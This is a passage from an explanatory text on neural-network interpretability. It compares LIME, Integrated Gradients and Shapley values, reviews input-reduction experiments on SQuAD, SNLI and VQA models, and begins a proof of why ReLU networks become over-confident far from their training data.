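Their own test of faithfulness was narrower. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees that used at most ten words for any prediction, then counted how many of those words LIME found, which was more than 90% on average. This shows that LIME identifies the right words in simple models, including some with interactions. But the test didn't check the coefficients. If a prediction depended on "not" and "bad", any explanation that listed both words would score 100%. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derived a formula for the coefficients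 when the number of copies is large. It proves that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees, and leaves more complex models to future work.

### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Gradient times input and leave-one-out can give scores that sum to more or less than the output. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the scores to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output for the input $x$ and the output for a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. They call this property completeness. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in each feature:

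$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

They replaced the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which was usually accurate to within 5%. In the flat example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average derivative is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives $x$ a score of 1, the whole output.

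For $x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the derivative with respect to each feature at the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ is $\alpha$, which averages 1/2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Each feature gets a score of 1/2, and the scores sum to the output. The features of $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ get the same scores, even though raising only $x_1$ from 0 to 1 brings that function to 1/2 and leaves the product at 0. The scores therefore don't show that the product needs both features.

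Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. To apply them to a prediction, start with no features and add them one at a time. Credit each feature with the change in the output when it joins, and average these credits over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in the set $S$ present, and there are $n$ features in total, then

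$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

For "not bad", adding "not" first lowers the score by 0.5, and adding "bad" then raises it by 1.5. In the other order, "bad" lowers the score by 2 and "not" then raises it by 3. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad", the same as the coefficients of the equally weighted linear fit. The two methods always agree for two features but can differ for three or more.

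Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that Shapley values are the best choice for any explanation of the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, DeepLIFT and several other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores sum to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Their version, SHAP, defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$.

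They also showed that LIME's own regression can compute Shapley values if a copy that keeps $s$ of the $n$ components has the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

This weight is infinite for the full input and the empty one, so the fit must match the model exactly on both. In the "not bad" example, all the error is therefore in the predictions for the single words. The explanation predicts 1.25 for "not" alone, where the model gives −0.5, and −0.25 for "bad" alone, where the model gives −2. Each prediction is too high by 1.75, which is half of the interaction.

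The theorem establishes which additive explanation to use, but it assumes that the explanation should be additive. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values for a patient with both are 1 and 1. Someone who read them as effects would expect curing the cough to lower the score from 2 to 1, but it would raise the score to 5. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit between the symptoms, and SHAP matched their most common answer much better than the competing methods did. That supports Shapley values as a fair division of credit, but a fair division can still give the wrong prediction about curing one symptom.

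Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide an interaction differently. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, in proportion to their exponents, whereas Shapley values assign 1/2 to each. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) generalizes this comparison by describing how each method allocates the terms of a Taylor expansion to the features.

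Researchers disagree about how to divide credit for the minimum of two features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller feature along the whole path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature half. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues called the first answer misleading, because the output would be zero without $x_2$, and added a rule to DeepLIFT that divides the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Both answers are reasonable, because a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a small increase in $x_2$ does not, but setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

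Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. None of this changes the scores for the product. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not address interactions, and Integrated Hessians later extended it to pairs of features.

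### Completeness can hide an interaction

Three functions, compared at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, all output 1. The average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ has no interaction, the product $x_1 x_2$ needs both features, and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ needs only one of them. Every method gives the two features equal scores in each function.

| Score for each feature | Average | Product | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
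| Gradient | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear fit with equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the methods in the upper half of the table can distinguish the functions, because their scores don't have to sum to the output. For two features, the sum of the leave-one-out scores minus the total change in output equals the interaction. It is 2 − 1 = 1 for the product, 0 − 1 = −1 when either feature is enough, and 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 for "not bad". With more features, this difference combines all the interactions into one number, so it doesn't show which features are involved. It also disappears from a heatmap if the software rescales the scores to a fixed range of colours.

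### The case for linear explanations

A gradient is accurate for small changes. At (1, 1), raising both features of the product by 0.01 raises the output by 0.0201, and the gradient predicts 0.02. If both features double, the output rises by 3, but the gradient predicts only 2. It is hard to know how small a change has to be for the gradient to be accurate. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements of gradients between images and their adversarial copies suggest that even a change too small for a person to notice can be too large.

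Many useful findings don't depend on interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In both cases, the model wrongly relied on one feature, and a list of separate scores can show that well.

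The simpler methods fail more often on some tasks than on others. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues used different methods to choose which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset into another. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and they concluded that flat gradients are not a common problem on MNIST. They also trained a network on DNA sequences, and when it had to detect two patterns together, both methods sometimes missed one of them. Digits and DNA differ in many ways, but these results are consistent with the idea that scoring each input separately works worst when the label depends on a combination of inputs.

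Shapley values and Integrated Gradients at least include interactions in their totals. They give credit to a feature that matters only in combination with others, whereas the gradient of the product at (0, 0) gives it none. Anyone who needs to divide a prediction among features, for example to list the main reasons for an insurance price, may prefer these methods to ones whose scores add up to the wrong total.

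LIME doesn't require a linear model either. Ribeiro and colleagues defined it for any class of simple models, including decision trees, and chose linear ones for their experiments. Adding a term for the pair makes the "not bad" explanation exact:

$$g = -0.5\,z_{\text{not}} - 2\,z_{\text{bad}} + 3.5\,z_{\text{not}}\,z_{\text{bad}}$$

Adding interaction terms to LIME's linear model would give it many more coefficients. A 50-word review has 1,225 pairs of words and 19,600 triples, so LIME would need many more altered copies of the review to estimate them, and the user would have more to read.

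Another option is to replace the coefficients with a rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) tested a version of LIME that looks for conditions that almost guarantee the prediction. On two datasets, its rules were more precise than linear explanations that covered the same share of cases. *A Sea of Words* (2022) illustrates the later form of this method, Anchors, with a restaurant review that contains "not bad". When a review contains "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", the rule predicts that the model will classify it as positive, which is correct 97% of the time. The rule keeps "not" and "bad" together, but it doesn't show how much the pair contributes, and it applies to only 12% of cases.

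Users still have to choose among methods that often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline and the meaning of an absent feature. For example, one can replace an absent feature with typical values or with values likely given the remaining features. The two choices generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent. The paper recommends reporting these choices with every heatmap, but also cites an impossibility result implying that some disagreement is unavoidable.

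Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values also depend on the network's outputs for sentences with missing words and images with grey patches. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that such inputs can be very different from anything in the training data, so the output score may drop because the input is strange rather than because the missing part is important. Conversely, if a network stays confident when a sentence no longer makes sense, the missing words get low importance scores even though a person would need them to answer.

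## Removing words until the question makes no sense, 2018

Leave-one-out importance and gradient times input both rank words by how much a prediction depends on them. Feng and colleagues tested models for three tasks by repeatedly deleting the lowest-ranked word. The models often kept their predictions, with little loss of confidence, until only one or two words remained and people could no longer make much sense of the text. Someone who trusts such a ranking might have expected the remaining words to justify the prediction. Feng and colleagues attribute the result partly to over-confidence and partly to second-order sensitivity, the tendency of a heatmap to change sharply after an edit that barely changes the prediction.

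### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues scored words by leave-one-out importance, using the probability $f(y \mid x)$ of the label $y$ that the model predicts for the full sentence $x$:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word $i$. Calculating these scores for a sentence of $n$ words takes $n$ extra runs of the model. To save time, they used the gradient with respect to each word's embedding $e_i$:

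$$g(x_i \mid x) \approx e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(y \mid x)}{\partial e_i}$$

This approximation is gradient times input, summed over the dimensions of the embedding. Feng and colleagues report that it selected the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

The gradient estimates the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero. Deleting the word is different because it also shifts every later word to an earlier position. This difference still matters for language models. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) ranks the words of a prompt by leave-one-out deletion. But to suppress a word while the model answers, it zeroes the internal vectors through which that word affects the rest of the text, so that the other words keep their positions.

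Input reduction repeats three steps:

1. Score every remaining word.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shorter text. If the prediction is still $y$, return to step 1. Otherwise, put the word back and stop.

The scores are recalculated in every round, so a word that ranked last at the start can rank first later. Because the stopping rule depends only on the prediction, the procedure could reduce a sentence to one word while the model's confidence fell. Feng and colleagues therefore measured confidence separately.

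Always deleting the lowest-ranked word may not lead to the shortest text. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once and may delete any of the $k$ lowest-ranked words at each step. They set $k$ to five, since larger values gave similar results. For a text with $L$ words left, the beam size was

$$\max(1, \min(5, L - 3))$$

So the search considered five deletions for a text of eight or more words, two for a text of five words, and one for a text of four or fewer.

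Each of the three tasks pairs a text with something else, and Feng and colleagues shortened only one part:

- In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a paragraph. They shortened the question. The model, DrQA, uses one classifier for the first word of the answer and another for the last, then selects the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. A prediction counted as unchanged only if the span was exactly the same.
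- In SNLI, the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened the hypothesis. The model, BiMPM, compares the two sentences using recurrent networks.
- In VQA, the model answers a question about an image. They shortened the question. The model combines an image network, ResNet-152, with an LSTM that reads the question.

Leaving the paragraph intact matters for SQuAD. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) point out in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* that someone who could also shorten the paragraph could delete everything except the answer, leaving the model nothing else to select.

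### What people made of the reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues report that the mean length fell from 11.5 words to 2.3 on SQuAD, from 7.5 to 1.5 on SNLI and from 6.2 to 2.3 on VQA. Model confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on VQA. The question "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" shrank to "Where", and "Where was the Central Secretariat based?" to "the based". Results were similar on sentiment analysis and on Quizbowl, a quiz game. They presented SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, which each pair two inputs, because a two-word question clearly lacks the information a person would need to answer it.

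To test that impression, they took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the full versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a second test, workers saw the original example with two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting random words, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

| Task | Human accuracy, full | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred the reduced version to the random one |
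|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct answer. The model was equally accurate on the original and reduced versions of these examples, because input reduction keeps only texts that leave the prediction unchanged.

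The evidence is strongest for SQuAD, where people lost most of their accuracy and hardly preferred the reduced questions to random fragments. It is weaker for SNLI, where human accuracy averaged over the three classes fell from 69% to 47%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Some reduced SNLI hypotheses still suggest a label. For the premise "a man in a black shirt is playing a guitar", the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" was reduced to "blue", which a person can see suggests a contradiction. Feng and colleagues' statement that the reduced examples don't support any label is therefore too strong for this task.

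Feng and colleagues also gave 50 reduced SNLI examples from each of the three classes to the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different architecture from BiMPM. It made the same prediction as BiMPM 81.3% of the time. The fragments' effect therefore doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one network, possibly because both networks learned the same shortcuts from SNLI. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a model can learn to predict SNLI labels from the hypotheses without seeing the premises.

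### The "Broncos" path

The table shows one complete reduction, including where the question stops making sense. The question is about a paragraph that says the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The last column gives the product of the probabilities of the answer's first and last words.

| Question | Next word deleted | First word | Last word | Product |
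|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | Broncos | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | the (first) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | for | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | Bowl | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super ? | the | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super ? | Where | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
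| did practice Super ? | (end) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The model selects "Stanford University" every time. After the first deletion, the question could be about either team, so a careful reader would give each location a probability of about one half. The model's product stays at about 0.8, rising slightly, and falls only when "Where" is removed.

The gradient had ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the full question, but Feng and colleagues do not consider this an error in the gradient. Deleting "Broncos" leaves the model's confidence unchanged, so a heatmap that leaves the word uncoloured describes the model correctly. A reader who notices that the key word has no colour can also see the model's fault. A single heatmap would not show a fault that appeared only after several deletions, and Feng and colleagues recommend input reduction as a stress test for such cases.

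The model may be matching the question to the wording of the paragraph. A question with "where" and "practice" is closer to "practiced at Stanford University" than to "used the San Jose State practice facility", so the team's name may add little. The path is consistent with this guess but does not test it.

### Over-confidence and its causes

Feng and colleagues classify their reduced inputs as rubbish examples, like the noise images that fool image classifiers. Unlike Gaussian noise, which is very far from any photograph, the ambiguous Broncos question is one word away from a valid question, so a person typing too quickly could produce such an input by accident.

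Feng and colleagues' main explanation is that models are not ordinarily trained to be uncertain about fragments. They also tested a narrower explanation, the overfitting that Guo and colleagues had observed late in training. If overfitting were the whole cause, input reduction should work less well on versions of the model saved earlier. They ran it on DrQA after every training epoch, and the early versions gave similar results. Stopping training sooner would therefore not solve the problem, though the result does not show how much overfitting adds to it. They also expected little from temperature scaling, which does not target particular inputs.

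### Training for uncertainty on reduced inputs

If the model is confident on fragments because nobody trained it otherwise, training on fragments should help. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the whole training set and collected the results in a set $\tilde{\mathcal{X}}$. When beam search found several reduced versions of the same minimum length, they kept them all. They then continued training each model to maximise

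$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{\mathcal{X}}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on full examples. The second rewards entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same. With three labels, the maximum is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and they set it to 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. They trained by alternating between two batches of full examples and two of reduced ones.

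Accuracy on full examples hardly changed, going from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, from 85.71 to 85.72 on SNLI and from 61.61 to 61.54 on VQA. The researchers then ran input reduction again on the new models. The mean length of the reduced inputs rose from 2.27 words to 4.97 on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question, which had shrunk to "did" with a confidence of 0.91, now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?" with a confidence of 0.52. Another reduced question changed from "The based" to "was Central Secretariat based".

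With the new fragments, people's F1 on SQuAD rose from 31.72 to 51.61, and their accuracy on VQA rose from 40.60% to 51.85%. On SNLI, their accuracy rose by about five points for entailment and three for contradiction, but fell by two for neutral examples. Longer fragments give people more information, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the model now keeps better words. The comparison with random deletions is more informative, because Feng and colleagues matched the lengths again. On SQuAD, workers preferred the reduced version in 62.75% of choices, up from 53.70%. That share rose by seven to eight points in each SNLI class, though only from 42% to 51% for entailment, and stayed at about 62% on VQA.

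Feng and colleagues also trained models to give high-entropy predictions on fragments of the same length made by deleting words at random. This didn't raise accuracy on full examples or make the reduced inputs longer. The benefit therefore comes from training on the particular fragments that the model is confident about, rather than on incomplete text in general. In Nguyen and colleagues' work on fooling images, a new search could still fool the retrained MNIST networks, which suggests some caution. Feng and colleagues' new search found more sensible fragments, but on SNLI it could still cut a hypothesis to about two words.

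### Reduced inputs in pre-trained models

DrQA and BiMPM were small recurrent networks, and larger models with more knowledge of language might have needed more of the question. Longpre and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, two transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. On SQuAD, the mean question length fell from 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet, compared with 2.04 for DrQA. Across six datasets, the two transformers' mean reduced lengths were between 1.05 and 2.65 tokens. People could give the exact answer to 32% of BERT's reduced SQuAD questions, compared with 82.3% of the full questions and 17% of questions with words deleted at random.

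In 85% of the SQuAD cases, BERT was more confident about the reduced question than about the full one. Some of that rise must come from the search itself, which at each step deletes the word whose removal leaves confidence highest. A BERT model trained on SQuAD had an F1 of 87.7 on both the full and the reduced questions, but only 26.4 on questions that Longpre and colleagues had cut at random to the same length. In the 2018 study, people had shown almost no preference between reduced and randomly cut SQuAD questions. The words left by input reduction therefore matter to the model's answers, even though people can't see why.

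Longpre and colleagues argue that these words carry a useful signal. They trained ten SQuAD models that differed only in their random seeds and compared the reduced questions within five pairs of models. The average word overlap was 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random fragments. Models with different architectures or training datasets also agreed more than chance would predict. Models trained on different datasets tended to perform better on each other's reduced questions than on random fragments. On average, the reduced questions closed 46.6% of the gap between performance on random fragments and on full questions.

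They conclude that neither poor calibration nor the biases of a single dataset explains the reduced questions. The conclusion about dataset bias has more support. If the fragments reflected one group's quirks in writing questions, they would not transfer so well to datasets that other groups made differently. All the datasets could still share a bias, however. The most common reduced question on SQuAD was the empty string, at 40%, which suggests that for many paragraphs the model has a default answer that the question does little to change. The most common words in the rest were "what", "?", "who", "how" and "when". A model that looks for a person after "who" would do fairly well on any of these datasets.

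They argue against poor calibration as the explanation because earlier studies found that pre-trained transformers were better calibrated than older models, including on unfamiliar datasets. But a model can be well calibrated on questions that people have written and still be highly confident on "did". The finding does show that better calibration on ordinary text doesn't remove the problem. It doesn't undermine Feng and colleagues' main explanation, that training doesn't constrain a model's output on fragments.

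Longpre and colleagues also tested whether entropy training improves models in general. Applying a simplified version to BERT raised the share of reduced questions that people could answer exactly from 32% to 43.5%. But F1 fell by 0.2 points on average on the dataset used for training, by 2.7 on other datasets and by 0.6 on an adversarial version of SQuAD. The effects varied widely. On the adversarial questions, the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1 points, while the one trained on SearchQA lost 4.0. Making the reduced questions more readable did not improve performance overall, which is weak evidence that the unreadable ones contain something useful.

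Later experiments with language models support the idea that unreadable text can carry a usable signal. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used a search to turn the instructions in a small training set into strings that look unnatural to people, then trained three models on them. These models won 47% to 52% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the original instructions. The paper attributes this to the models ignoring the irrelevant tokens and combining the relevant ones. These strings replace whole instructions, so they may keep much more of the original meaning than a one-word question does.

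Reduction doesn't always end in nonsense. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applied delta debugging, a related method from software testing, to prompts that teach a language model a task by example. The method deletes large pieces first and smaller ones later, as long as the model's output stays equivalent to the original. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, it removed 65.3% of the characters in the examples on average. It removed the most for the two largest models, at 85.8% and 79.1%. Mostly identifiers, constraints and logical expressions remained, while ordinary prose tended to disappear. A SQuAD question only has to direct the model to one span in a paragraph, but this task requires a structured output that depends on many parts of the example, so a single word could hardly be enough.

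### Why the heatmap shifts

The second explanation is that a word's importance score can change sharply when another word is removed. Feng and colleagues recomputed the leave-one-out scores after every deletion from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?". After they deleted "contest", "advertisement" was the most important word. They then deleted "QuickBooks", the least important word, and "advertisement" became the least important. The model's answer stayed the same throughout.

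Ghorbani and colleagues had shown that a deliberate search can find small changes to an image that alter the heatmap but not the prediction. Feng and colleagues got a similar result without a search, by deleting only the words that the heatmap ranked lowest. They describe the model as having low first-order but high second-order sensitivity to the deleted word, meaning that the deletion hardly changes the output but does change the effects of other words.

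The size of the change follows from the definition of an interaction. Let $v$ be the model's score for a label, with $N$ the full set of words. The leave-one-out importance of word $i$ is

$$s_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus i)$$

After word $j$ has gone, the importance of word $i$ is

$$s_i' = v(N \setminus j) - v(N \setminus \{i,j\})$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$s_i' - s_i = -\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus i) - v(N \setminus j) + v(N \setminus \{i,j\})\big] = -I_{ij}$$

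The expression in brackets is the interaction between words $i$ and $j$ when all the other words are present. Deleting either word therefore changes the importance of the other by minus their interaction. If the importance of "advertisement" fell when "QuickBooks" was deleted, the two words had a positive interaction equal to the fall.

The toy scores for "not bad" follow this rule. With both words present, "not" has an importance of 3. Removing "bad" leaves "not", which scores −0.5, and the empty text scores 0, so the importance of "not" falls to −0.5. This change of −3.5 is the negative of the interaction, 3.5.

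The most misleading case is two redundant words. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "excellent", and the model's score is 1 if either word is present and 0 if neither is.

| Words present | Score | Importance of "superb" | Importance of "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" alone | 1 | 1 | absent |
| "excellent" alone | 1 | absent | 1 |
| neither | 0 | absent | absent |

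With both words present, each has an importance of 0, because the other alone keeps the model's score at 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Deleting either word therefore raises the importance of the other by 1, although the model's score does not change. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated the same failure with a capped sum of two inputs.

Input reduction handles this example well. It deletes one of the two words without lowering the model's confidence, then recomputes the scores. The other word now has an importance of 1, so it stays. The heatmap has changed as much as possible, yet the model is behaving sensibly and the reduced text makes sense. A shifting heatmap is therefore evidence of interaction, but we have to read the remaining words to tell whether the model is also at fault.

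The reduced text still leaves out half of the explanation, because "superb" would have supported the prediction as well as "excellent" did. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar example, in which either "Tastes good" or "Tastes refreshing" is enough for the prediction, and observes that many methods return only one such set of words. It also warns that a set can appear sufficient merely because of how the model reacts to deletions, and the question "did" could be described this way.

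### Single and joint deletions

A defender of heatmaps could reply that a leave-one-out score is only supposed to describe the deletion of one word from the full text, so a heatmap can't be wrong about what happens after five deletions. The formula partly supports this defence. Both zeros in the redundant-words example correctly measure the effect of deleting one word, and so did the low score for "Broncos".

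But leave-one-out scores poorly predict the effect of deleting two words together, because their sum differs from that effect by the interaction between the words. For the redundant words, the scores add up to 0, but deleting both lowers the output by 1.

No other way of assigning one number per feature solves this in general. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) considered whether the scores of any set of features add up to the change in output when all of them are removed. It proved that the methods it compared achieve this for sets of every size only if the model behaves linearly. In the defence's favour, the paper also argues that removing one feature at a time is better for explaining each feature in isolation, while Integrated Gradients is better for capturing several features together.

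Input reduction also has a different purpose from a heatmap. It looks for a small set of words that is enough for the prediction, whereas Shapley values, for example, divide the credit among all the words. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) shows that these two kinds of explanation can differ even for trivial models, though each is correct by its own definition. For the redundant words, Shapley values give each word 1/2, and input reduction returns one word. A mismatch between a heatmap and a reduced text is therefore not enough to show that either is wrong.

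But people do use heatmaps to judge several words at once. A common test of a heatmap deletes all its highest-ranked words together and checks whether the prediction changes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes this test and points out that explaining predictions with heatmaps assumes different parts of the input contribute independently. A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), suggests that one could read a heatmap more modestly, as a list of pairwise statements about which part matters more. Even that reading is unstable when words interact. In the QuickBooks question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single deletion. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that a component has no importance of its own if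 the effect of removing it depends on another component.

The defence therefore holds for single deletions but not for the way people commonly use the scores. Deleting every word with a score of 0 from the review with "superb" and "excellent" would remove both words and lose the whole output.

### A model can have either fault without the other

Over-confidence and interactions are separate problems, as two small models show. They are easy to confuse because input reduction exposes both in the same experiment.

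The first is a linear two-class text classifier. Its logit is the sum of one weight per word, and it has learned a weight of 3 for the word "did". It therefore classifies the text "did" with a confidence of 0.95, although the word means nothing on its own. The model is over-confident, but a heatmap of the logit's gradient explains its prediction exactly. The gradient gives "did" a score of 3, and deleting "did" lowers the logit by 3 whatever the other words are. The Hessian of the logit is zero, so the words don't interact and their scores don't change when other words are removed.

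The second model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all reviews contain "not", half contain "bad", and the two words occur independently. When a review contains both words or neither, it is positive 80% of the time. When it contains exactly one, it is positive 20% of the time. A model that outputs these probabilities always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. The data cover all four combinations, so no input is unfamiliar. Yet the interaction between the words is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2. The best additive fit over the four cases gives both words a weight of 0. Their Shapley values in a review that contains both are also 0, even though deleting either word lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.8 to 0.2.

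Fixing one fault therefore need not fix the other. Temperature scaling would make the linear model less confident but could not improve its explanation, which was already exact. Adding a pairwise term to the second model's explanation would make it exact without changing any probability. Feng and colleagues' entropy training targets over-confidence, and they judged it by the length of the reduced texts and people's reactions to them, which don't measure how much the heatmap shifts.

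The two faults do become hard to separate when the importance scores are differences in probability, as in Feng and colleagues' formula. For example, a linear classifier might have a weight of 4 each for "superb" and "excellent" and no other weights. The logit is 8 with both words, 4 with one and 0 with neither, which gives probabilities of 0.9997, 0.982 and 0.5. Deleting one word lowers the probability by only 0.018, but deleting both lowers it by 0.4997. The interaction is therefore −0.46 on the probability scale, although it is zero on the logit scale.

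Over-confidence produces most of this interaction. At a temperature of 4, the three probabilities are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.5, so each word has an importance of 0.15 and the interaction shrinks to −0.08. A very confident model can have an almost blank leave-one-out heatmap just because its probability is so close to 1 that deleting any single word barely changes it. Scoring the words by their effect on the logit avoids this, and any interaction that remains comes from how the model combines the words.

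## Why ReLU networks grow confident far from their training data, from 2018

Confidence depends on the differences between logits, and a ReLU network does not limit how large those differences can become. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 1 as we like. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that such errors come from networks being too linear. A deep ReLU network is only piecewise linear, however, so the proof has to account for the boundaries between the linear pieces.

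### The proof

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and within each one the logits have the form

$$f(x) = Vx + c$$

The matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class. The proof multiplies the input $x$ by a growing number $a$, so the point $ax$ moves away from the origin along the ray through $x$.

1. Beyond some value of $a$, the ray stays in one region. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A ray therefore can't leave a region and come back, and it runs out of new regions to enter.
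2. In that last region, the difference between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$f_k(ax) - f_l(ax) = a\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (c_k - c_l)$$

3. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. The term with $a$ in it grows linearly and the other term stays fixed, so the logit of class $k$ pulls away from all the others.
4. The softmax probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(f_k - f_l)}}$$

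Every term in the sum goes to zero, so $p_k$ goes to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the logit gap is 0.5a. The confidence is 0.73 at a = 2 and 0.993 at a = 10. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but the network still reaches 0.993 at a = 20. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the predictions at large a have high confidence.

The theorem assumes that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region. If two classes shared a row, their logits would stay a fixed distance apart and neither class's probability could approach 1. Hein and colleagues think this would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network. The theorem holds for "almost any" input, rather than every input, because two classes can tie exactly in a few directions.

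Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every training point, all the bumps fade to zero, so all the logits become equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

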